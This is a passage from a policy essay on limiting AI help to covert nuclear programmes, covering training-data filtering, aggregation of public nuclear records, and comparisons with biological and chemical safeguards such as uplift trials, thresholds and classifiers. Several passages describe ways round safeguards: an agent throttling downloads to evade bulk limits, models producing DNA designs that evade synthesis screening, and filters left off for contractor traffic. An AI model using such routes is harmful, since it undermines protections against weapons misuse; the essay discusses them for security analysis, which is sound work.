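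Filtering also does not affect models that are already public, which a programme can keep using. Filtering by one developer therefore changes little unless others do the same, and even then the benefit would come only as newer models surpassed the older ones. AE Studio led the GRAM research, and its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the method a promising way to make open-weight models safer, since a developer could delete the sensitive modules before release.

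Some developers of open-weight models, including OpenAI for its gpt-oss models, say they filter their training data for safety. EleutherAI complained in a blog post on the 2025 *Deep Ignorance* study that none of them had described their methods. Without such descriptions, a government worried about uranium enrichment cannot tell whether the filters removed nuclear texts.

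## Limiting what AI can assemble from public and company records

Organisations that hold nuclear records can limit the information available to AI models by controlling which documents become public and which AI systems may read the rest. These controls also limit the information available to a model that someone runs on their own computer, which classifiers and account checks do not restrict.

### Why the records are public

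Regulators publish licence applications and environmental reviews so that people outside the industry can check whether a plant is safe. Court records are open because the public has an interest in how judges settle disputes. American law gives the public a right to take part in the licensing and oversight of reactors. In *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors From Public Disclosure*, a paper for the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Reyes (2004) explained that people cannot use this right meaningfully without information about how a plant is designed and run.

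The volume of these records used to protect them. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) suggests that openness may have posed less risk when people often had to request documents and combine them by hand. A language model can read thousands of pages quickly and cheaply, so combining them no longer takes a patient specialist.

Officials worried about aggregating information long before language models existed. In May 2009 the US government's printing office posted a 266-page draft list of American civilian nuclear sites and activities, which several agencies had prepared for the IAEA. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009) that most of the nuclear information in the list was already public. Four departments and agencies had checked that the list contained nothing of direct national security significance.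 But officials told GAO that putting the information in one document had made it sensitive.

The same officials saw no sign that the release had damaged national security. The Federation of American Scientists was surprised, in *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage*, that the auditors still accepted the "sensitive" label. The criticism is fair, but six months without visible harm is not much reassurance, because anyone who had used the list is unlikely to have announced it.

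### What the 2025 workshops concluded

In the second half of 2025, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and the Frontier Model Forum brought nuclear security specialists together with AI developers. The discussions covered theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear sites, so they are only indirectly relevant to knowledge of enrichment or reprocessing.

The participants' main worry was aggregation, including a model's ability to guess what someone has blacked out of a document. Some doubted that the newest models add much to older tools. Case Lackner and Kara accept that this is uncertain, and nobody at the workshops measured the difference. The doubt is more convincing for finding documents, which search engines already do well, than for interpreting technical ones, where language models have improved a great deal.

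Case Lackner and Kara conclude that AI developers and the nuclear security community should share responsibility, but that more of it will fall on the nuclear community, partly because users can remove the protections from open-weight models and some developers may never add any. This conclusion suits the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies and paid for the workshops, but the argument about open-weight models still holds. Case Lackner and Kara also think governments may need to discuss how much information about nuclear sites to release. The Forum mentions limiting sensitive public information as one option, alongside filtering training data.

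Public records are probably less useful to a covert enrichment programme than the workshops' concerns might suggest. The details it most needs are mostly classified or commercially secret, so they should not be in public files. A model might still infer some of them from public records, much as Howard Morland did for his 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb. No one appears to have published a test of how much a model could infer.

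### Why recall after publication is weak

In March 2006 the office of John Negroponte, the US Director of National Intelligence, began posting documents that American forces had captured in Iraq. Members of Congress had pressed for the release, hoping the documents would show how dangerous Saddam Hussein had been. Officials had reviewed and cleared them for release, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*.

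The review missed a good deal of sensitive material. In April the head of the UN inspectors for Iraq raised concerns about a file on chemical weapons, and Negroponte's office took it down about a week later (Kerr, *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist*). In October scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained about sensitive nuclear information on the site, and officials removed two more documents (Broad 2006, *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site*). The office closed the whole site only on 2 November, after The New York Times reported that some of the papers might help others develop nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors had discussed their concerns about the site among themselves but had not yet warned the United States.

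By then the site had been open for seven and a half months. Closing it kept out new visitors, but the government could not retrieve what earlier visitors had downloaded or know who held copies. In 2009, the printing office recalled the paper copies of the American list and locked about 670 of them in a safe, but the Federation of American Scientists had already reposted the file. Copies were still on several websites more than four months later. AI makes recall even less effective, because a developer may have trained a model on a page before it was removed, and deleting the page does not change the model.

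The US Department of Defense recently tried a much larger recall. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), on 30 July 2026 it moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports on weapons tests to a restricted network because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "vulnerability profiles". The reports are not about nuclear technology, but the reasoning would apply equally to nuclear records.

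This recall was also incomplete. Responsible Statecraft found that the department had removed only the pages that linked to the reports, so anyone with the right address could still open many of them. The watchdog group POGO preserved copies and argued that the law requires the department to post such reports online. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote in a letter that Congress has always intended the reports to have an unclassified version, so that someone makes sure the department fixes dangerous faults. A foreign intelligence service may well have saved the reports years ago, in which case the recall mainly hinders American journalists and voters.

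### Redaction and blanket secrecy

Because recall works so badly, most of the protection has to come before publication. Redacting sensitive passages and publishing the rest withholds the least from the public. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, a company that wants the NRC to withhold something must ask when it submits the document and mark the pages. The NRC has no duty to check unmarked documents. These rules may protect a trade secret on a particular page, but they don't require anyone to consider what that page reveals when combined with other companies' filings.

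Reyes warned that withholding facts already available in textbooks or on other websites can reduce openness without obstructing an adversary. He also wrote that the value of withholding depends on how much the adversary knows. AI could therefore weaken some redactions that worked in 2004, because a less knowledgeable reader can now ask a model to explain the unredacted parts. Redaction should still work for specific facts that appear nowhere else.

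Officials who don't trust redaction may withhold whole categories of documents instead, but this went badly for the NRC. In 2004 the Department of Energy noticed that the NRC's website contained protected information about Nuclear Fuel Services, a Tennessee company that makes uranium fuel for the US Navy. The NRC responded by sealing every document about that company and one other, according to CBS News' *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*. It removed more than 1,740 documents from its public archive.

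In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the Tennessee plant. The NRC concluded that the leak could have led to an uncontrolled chain reaction, which would probably have killed or seriously harmed at least one worker. It changed the plant's licence and gave the public 20 days to request a hearing. But Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007) reports that the NRC had stamped the notice "official use only", so the public could not find out about the changes. The public learned of the leak more than a year later from a report to Congress, in which the commissioners had voted to name the plant.

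Reyes, still the NRC's executive director for operations, conceded that "the pendulum maybe swung too far". The NRC (2007) released the main papers that July. Its staff then had to review about 1,900 more, which was expected to take until at least May 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC to release documents*.

*NRC Restores Public Access to Information* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes a second blanket policy, which lasted longer. From late 2004 the NRC withheld everything that reactor owners sent it about fire protection and emergency planning. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the documents probably contained nothing useful to a saboteur. The commissioners ended the policy in 2015. By then the agency and the industry had agreed on what counted as sensitive and how to mark it, so staff could withhold only the sensitive material.

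### Tiered access and delayed release

Tiered access gives sensitive documents to only some people. The NRC can already do this in a licensing dispute by giving documents to the parties under a protective order that forbids them to pass the information on. This helps people who have already joined a case, but not a reporter or neighbour who doesn't know there is anything to contest, as was true of everyone in Tennessee.

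A regulator could instead let anyone read individual documents but restrict bulk copying. That would restore some of the protection that paper files gave, and local residents would hardly notice. It would not affect existing copies, and there must be many, since companies such as Atomic Canyon have trained models on huge collections of nuclear documents. An AI agent could also collect documents slowly enough to stay within the limit.

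Delayed release suits information that soon goes out of date, such as a plant's current configuration. It would do little to protect enrichment know-how, because even a decades-old centrifuge design would still be useful to a new programme. Delay can also prevent oversight if the deadline for objecting passes before the documents appear. Regulators could avoid this by starting the objection period on the day of release, but this would slow licensing.

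### Checking a release with AI

An agency could also use a model to check for aggregation before it publishes. Staff would ask the model what it can conclude from the records already public, then add the new documents and ask again. If the model reaches a sensitive conclusion only the second time, the staff have something to redact. If it reaches that conclusion both times, withholding the new documents would achieve little, and by Reyes's reasoning the agency should probably release them.

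No regulator appears to have published a trial of this. The results would apply only to the model the agency used, and a later model might infer more from the same records. A specialist would have to judge whether the model's conclusions were true, which is also what makes nuclear uplift hard to test. The agency would have to keep the results secret because they would show what could be inferred from the public record. Outsiders then could not tell whether officials were withholding too much, unless an independent reviewer had the power to order a release.

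A model would not fix ordinary administrative confusion either. The agencies that prepared the 2009 list knew it was sensitive, but it reached the public because they labelled it inconsistently and congressional staff did not recognise the label "Sensitive but Unclassified". The American government had more than 107 such markings at the time.

AI would also make it practical to recheck old archives. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC issued guidance telling staff not to review widely available documents systematically, and to consider the cost before removing one. That approach still seems sensible because recalling published documents works so poorly, and agencies would do better to spend the effort on new documents.

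### AI tools inside companies and regulators

Nuclear companies also hold records that they never publish, which would be far more useful to a covert programme than published ones. More and more of these records now pass through AI tools, including the software that links classified and other systems at the enrichment company Centrus.

In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) warn that licensing tools could spread nuclear know-how. In a presentation they quote, Microsoft said that generative AI for licensing needs "real-time and project specific data" as well as old licensing files. Guerra and Khlaaf infer that companies and regulators will have to hand over sensitive information to AI providers, which lack the expertise to recognise nuclear secrets or manage their misuse. Attackers might then obtain this information from the providers' systems,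 or users might extract it from a model trained on it. They add that legislators and regulators have not adapted export controls to this use of AI.

Who has custody of the data matters, especially at enrichment and reprocessing companies. Most of what goes into a reactor licence would not help anyone enrich uranium, so calling the knowledge behind nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons "analogous" overstates the case. The risk also depends on whether a model is trained on a document or only shown it to get an answer. Training can leave traces in the model for as long as it exists, and Westinghouse, the reactor company, trained its licensing model on its own proprietary data. Showing a model a document need not change the model, so the risk then depends on how long the provider keeps the text, who can read it, and whether the provider later uses it for training.

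No AI developer appears to have answered the warning directly. Announcements of licensing tools tend to focus on speed. For example, *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (Axios, 2025) describes a plan to automate parts of the review process. Regulators have been a little more specific. In 2024, those of the US, UK and Canada recommended boundaries for AI tools, including restrictions on data, according to *US Nuclear Commission Calls for Strong Safeguards Ahead of AI Adoption* (Barlaskar, 2024).

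The NRC's chatbot, SimplifAI, runs on an OpenAI model but answers from the agency's documents instead of the web. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that the agency is also testing models from OpenAI and Google, and that its chief data officer said it was doing so only with public data. These are sensible precautions, but even if a chatbot doesn't use the web, staff questions may still be sent to a provider's servers. The public inventory in NRC's *How We Are Using AI* leaves out sensitive uses by design, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency has any.

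AI models can be properly isolated, as NNSA showed by testing Claude in a top secret environment. But new models can reach closed systems late, which is why Idaho National Laboratory had to run its drafting trial on an old one.

Keeping outsiders away does not prevent aggregation within the company. A tool that searches every department's files could let one employee, or an intruder with that employee's password, assemble information that the company had deliberately kept apart. The tool must therefore check whether each user may see each document and record what it retrieves. *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a post on the blog fissionstack, complains that the industry invented strict accounting for nuclear material but has nothing similar for the AI that drafts its licence applications.

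Licensing tools can also put company secrets into the public record, because they draft from confidential project data and much of what they draft ends up in public files. If a tool copies a sensitive detail onto a page that nobody marks as sensitive, the NRC has no duty to catch it. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that people tend to trust convincing machine-written text, and a reviewer may have hundreds of pages to read. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* has since called for a ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting, mainly because of the danger of errors. A ban would prevent such leaks but also give up the weeks of work that the tools save. Regulators could instead require a named engineer to check every AI-drafted page for sensitive details before the company submits it.

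## How the nuclear case differs from biology and chemistry

AI developers designed most of their protections against weapons misuse for biology and chemistry, where they think a model could help a weapon-maker most. Only some of those protections would suit the nuclear fuel cycle, because the three fields differ in what a weapon-maker lacks and in how much of the work outsiders can see. The table describes the usual case in each field.

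| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to material | States guard fissile material, and making it takes an industrial plant | Industry uses many of the starting chemicals, but treaty and export rules cover the most important | Many pathogens occur in nature, and a small sample can multiply |
| Size and visibility of facilities | Usually large, with detectable traces | Small for a single attack, industrial for military stocks | A laboratory that looks like any other |
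| Time and money | Years, and a government's budget | Months or years, with costs that rise with the quantity | Months for a known agent, at the cost of a laboratory |
| Likely actors | States | States and well-organised groups | States, groups and perhaps skilled individuals |
| Tacit knowledge | Matters most in building and running a plant | Matters, but many industrial chemists have relevant skills | Matters most at the laboratory bench |
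| Secrecy of key information | High for enrichment and weapon design | Mixed, since much older work is public | Low, since most research is open |
| Who can test models | Fully, only specialists with security clearances | Chemical weapons specialists, many of them in government | Companies, universities and research institutes |
| Inspection | IAEA safeguards in nearly every state | Treaty inspectors visit declared sites | No inspectorate |

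State programmes are often exceptions to these generalisations. The Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after joining the treaty that banned them.

### Material and inspection

A new nuclear programme has to make its fissile material or steal it from a guarded store. Biology has no such bottleneck, because living agents multiply and many are found in nature. Companies also sell DNA made to order, so a scientist can turn some genetic sequences from a computer file into physical material. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* notes that building engineered agents from AI designs is still not trivial but that the technical barriers keep falling. There is no similar trend for uranium, because it cannot be made from a digital design.

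Chemistry falls between the nuclear and biological cases. Chemical weapons are made from precursor chemicals, many of which industry uses in large quantities for ordinary products. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists the chemicals of most concern. Member states must declare plants that handle them above certain amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit some of those plants. This system resembles IAEA safeguards but is less thorough, because the chemical industry is too big to account for every kilogram. It also depends on honest declarations. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, and inspectors later found gaps in its declaration.

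The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Negotiations on a system to check compliance collapsed in 2001. Even a good inspectorate would have trouble, since the same laboratory can switch quickly from making vaccines to making weapons.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement with plenty of money and trained scientists, took an interest in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It made the nerve agent sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its biological attacks apparently killed nobody, and its interest in uranium never led to a weapon. A single group is weak evidence, but its record suggests that biology was harder than chemistry because it required more skill. If so, a tool that supplies skill could make more difference in biology.

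Anthropic reasons similarly in its February 2026 risk report, putting biology first because a pandemic could do enormous damage and AI might remove shortages of knowledge and skill that now hold attackers back. It ranks chemical weapons lower because attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to do as much damage, which would give the authorities chances to stop them. Anthropic therefore does less testing for chemical risks, and did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming for Claude Opus 5, although it monitors for these risks and blocks some content.

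### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology also has the best evidence on what a model adds to practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. Seventy-six participants could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

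The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five without AI (6.6 percent).

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

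Participants' experience helps explain the modest effect. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and supplies a task needed, and novices had trouble noticing the errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

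The trial cannot rule out a larger effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish, but far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. The models date from mid-2025, so today's would probably do better, particularly on the sequence work that the older ones failed at.

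Novices gain much more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little or no experience of complex experiments worked on biosecurity questions for up to 13 hours with several models. Their scores on one test rose about fourfold, and they beat experts on several tests. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that written tests overstate how much models help with laboratory work.

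The gap between a good answer and a working result is probably even wider for enrichment, because enrichment requires a whole plant. But a covert state programme would employ engineers, and Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more from a model than novices do, because they can spot its mistakes and know what to ask next. Their result is a reason to doubt that AI will soon turn amateurs into weapon-makers, but it is little evidence of how much AI would help a state.

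### When developers added protections

Developers acted on biology before anyone had shown that their models could help someone enough to make a weapon. In Anthropic's trial, which tested planning without laboratory work, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent and those using only the internet scored 25 percent. This 2.53-fold uplift was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still decided that it could not rule out the need for stronger protections, and applied them when it released the model in May 2025. It kept lighter protections for Claude Sonnet 4, which gave a 1.70-fold uplift.

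OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, treating it as highly capable in biology and chemistry although it had no definitive evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm. Herzog and colleagues write that several developers have added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The protections for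 CB-1 include classifiers that block answers as the model writes them, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model.

Whether Anthropic's models cross CB-2 became harder to judge during 2026. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without protections could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Fable 5, the public version, blocks questions about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Fable 5.1 did not cross CB-2, and kept the same biological protections. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, the outside reviewer MCNAIR urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests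 with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

Despite better science, assessing the biological risk from AI still requires judgement. In a post explaining its rewritten safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are released before the results arrive. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports the same complaint from experts, who added that tacit knowledge and the variability of biological data make uplift hard to measure.

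Anthropic handled uncertainty more cautiously in biology than in the nuclear case. In biology, it added protections because it could not show that a model was safe. It left nuclear weapons out of its main thresholds because of the material bottleneck, without publishing any test. Since that bottleneck stops the amateurs whom CB-1 describes, a useful nuclear threshold would look more like CB-2 and measure how much a model helps a team of experienced engineers with state funding.

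### Why nobody has run a nuclear version

Hong and colleagues could run their trial because working with a harmless virus requires much the same techniques as working with a dangerous one. They needed an ordinary laboratory and eight weeks, and the scientists who judged the results needed no security clearance.

Enrichment has no harmless stand-in of that kind. If the organisers had people practise on another element, they would still be teaching what export controls exist to contain, because separating that element's isotopes can take much the same equipment and skills.

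A comparable nuclear trial would also be hard to staff. Hong and colleagues planned for two groups of about 75 people each. Replacing each person with a team of ten would require about 1,500 engineers. Eight weeks would also cover only the early steps. Progress on those steps can be misleading, because the AI group in the biological trial was ahead at nearly every step but did not finish more often.

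Chemistry again falls between the biological and nuclear cases. Participants in a trial could practise general laboratory skills on harmless compounds and finish within weeks. The organisers would have to choose tasks carefully, because practice that resembled a real weapon too closely would be dangerous. No such trial appears to be public.

### Whether nuclear knowledge can be harmful by itself

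The Frontier Model Forum also argues that, unlike in biology and chemistry, it is difficult to identify nuclear knowledge that is "harmful in isolation" from threats to nuclear sites. An attacker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, so the Forum thinks it may be better to focus on securing sites than on what models can do.

American law is based on the idea that some nuclear knowledge is worth controlling wherever it appears. Facts about producing fissile material can be secret even if a private researcher discovers them, and giving unclassified advice on enrichment can require a licence. NNSA's list of warning signs for Anthropic's classifier seems to be based on the same idea, but the list is secret and may contain signs of a dangerous purpose more than dangerous facts.

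Most of the conflict arises because the two positions concern different users of the knowledge. The Forum was studying theft and sabotage, and it set weapons development aside. Enrichment know-how wouldn't help thieves, but it would help a state with uranium and factories but no experience. Congress created the Restricted Data category in 1946 chiefly to keep know-how from other governments. Both positions can therefore be right, though the Forum's conclusion doesn't extend to a covert state programme.

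The division between states and groups is not sharp, however. Khan's customers were states, but much of his supply network consisted of private dealers, who also handled know-how. A group that had already stolen fissile material would have overcome the main obstacle, so knowledge about weapons would matter a great deal to it. Case Lackner and Kara think public information might already be enough for a crude device, in which case secrecy could protect only the information that would make such a device more reliable or powerful.

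Very little knowledge would pass the test of being "harmful in isolation." Someone without a laboratory can't do harm with instructions for making a virus. Those instructions are dangerous because laboratories are common and supplies are fairly easy to get, whereas enrichment plants are rare and hard to acquire. The fields therefore differ in how much else a reader needs to cause harm, which depends on what the reader already has.

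A developer usually cannot tell whether a user works for a state, but it can sort questions by subject and assume the most worrying plausible user for each. That user is a government engineer for questions about enrichment and reprocessing, and a thief or saboteur for questions about guards, alarms and transport. Questions about security deserve a stricter response because a thief or saboteur may need only one answer, while the engineer needs thousands.

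### Where the nuclear case may be worse

Protections against biological and chemical misuse are mainly designed to stop people who depend on a commercial chatbot. But a state can run a model on its own computers. It might download an open-weight model or steal a better one. Anthropic's security measures are meant to stop most thieves, but explicitly not sophisticated insiders or state-sponsored programmes that target the company.

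A state also has more time. A small group trying to make a known biological agent might work for months, so its attempt could end before open-weight models match the best hosted models available when it began. That delay would matter little to an enrichment programme that runs for ten years. The programme can switch to each better model as it appears, keep every useful answer, and give the model a growing archive of the programme's measurements and failures. A model that was little help in the first year, when the programme had no data, might give good advice by the fifth.

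A long nuclear programme is easier to detect than a single attack, and it still needs equipment. But if the programme stays hidden, AI assistance accumulates in a way that it cannot for an attacker who makes one attempt. A state that has learned to enrich uranium keeps its trained staff even if bombs destroy the plant, and by then it is too late for controls on information to remove their expertise.

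Outsiders are also less likely to notice if the controls in the nuclear field are wrong, because no test results are public. In biology, Anthropic publishes tests that reviewers such as MCNAIR can dispute.

### Where the controls should sit

Material controls should be the main safeguard in the nuclear field, because every nuclear weapon requires fissile material. This is a reason to fund accounting, inspections and guards ahead of restrictions on chatbots when money is short. Controls on precursors provide a similar but weaker safeguard in chemistry.

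The nearest equivalent in biology to controls on nuclear material is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for "adaptive" screening of these orders, together with model testing, disease surveillance and faster development of medicines. AI could weaken the screening. Anthropic reports that in one automated test, Opus 5 produced workable designs that got past at least one screening method for seven of ten pathogens. The company is not confident that the result would hold in the real world. Controls on material and on models therefore depend on each other more in biology than in the nuclear field.

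Equipment is worth controlling when few legitimate buyers need it. Much of the equipment in an enrichment or reprocessing plant fits that description, although Kemp's work suggests that a competent state can now build a basic centrifuge without controlled imports. Biological and chemical equipment is harder to restrict because hospitals, universities and factories routinely buy it.

The case for controlling information depends largely on how much of it is still secret. Biologists publish most of their work, and withdrawing it would damage medicine and public health while leaving many copies in circulation. For enrichment, governments and companies already keep many important details secret. Keeping those details out of training data and poorly safeguarded AI tools would do little harm to research, because researchers never had access to them. General nuclear science, like most biology, is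 already public, so trying to hide it would be futile.

Controls on the model itself matter most in biology, where they may be one of the last barriers before someone starts laboratory work. Blocking answers there is worth some inconvenience, especially since developers can exempt professionals. Anthropic allows one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions and has granted a few hundred to other users. In chemistry, Anthropic's blocking classifiers focus on weapons content with no civil use, which avoids blocking ordinary chemists. In the nuclear case, an AI developer could likewise block content with no civil use, such as help with weapon design, and rely on account review for enrichment and reprocessing, where a user's purpose is rarely clear from a single question.

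Any of these model controls can fail through oversight. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from the contractors who help train its models. About 50,000 people had that access, and many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out even an amateur attacker. Such a gap is more dangerous in biology than in the nuclear field, where a user who gets every answer still needs uranium and a plant to process it. AI developers can therefore answer borderline nuclear questions from students and engineers while watching for accounts whose activity starts to resemble a weapons programme.
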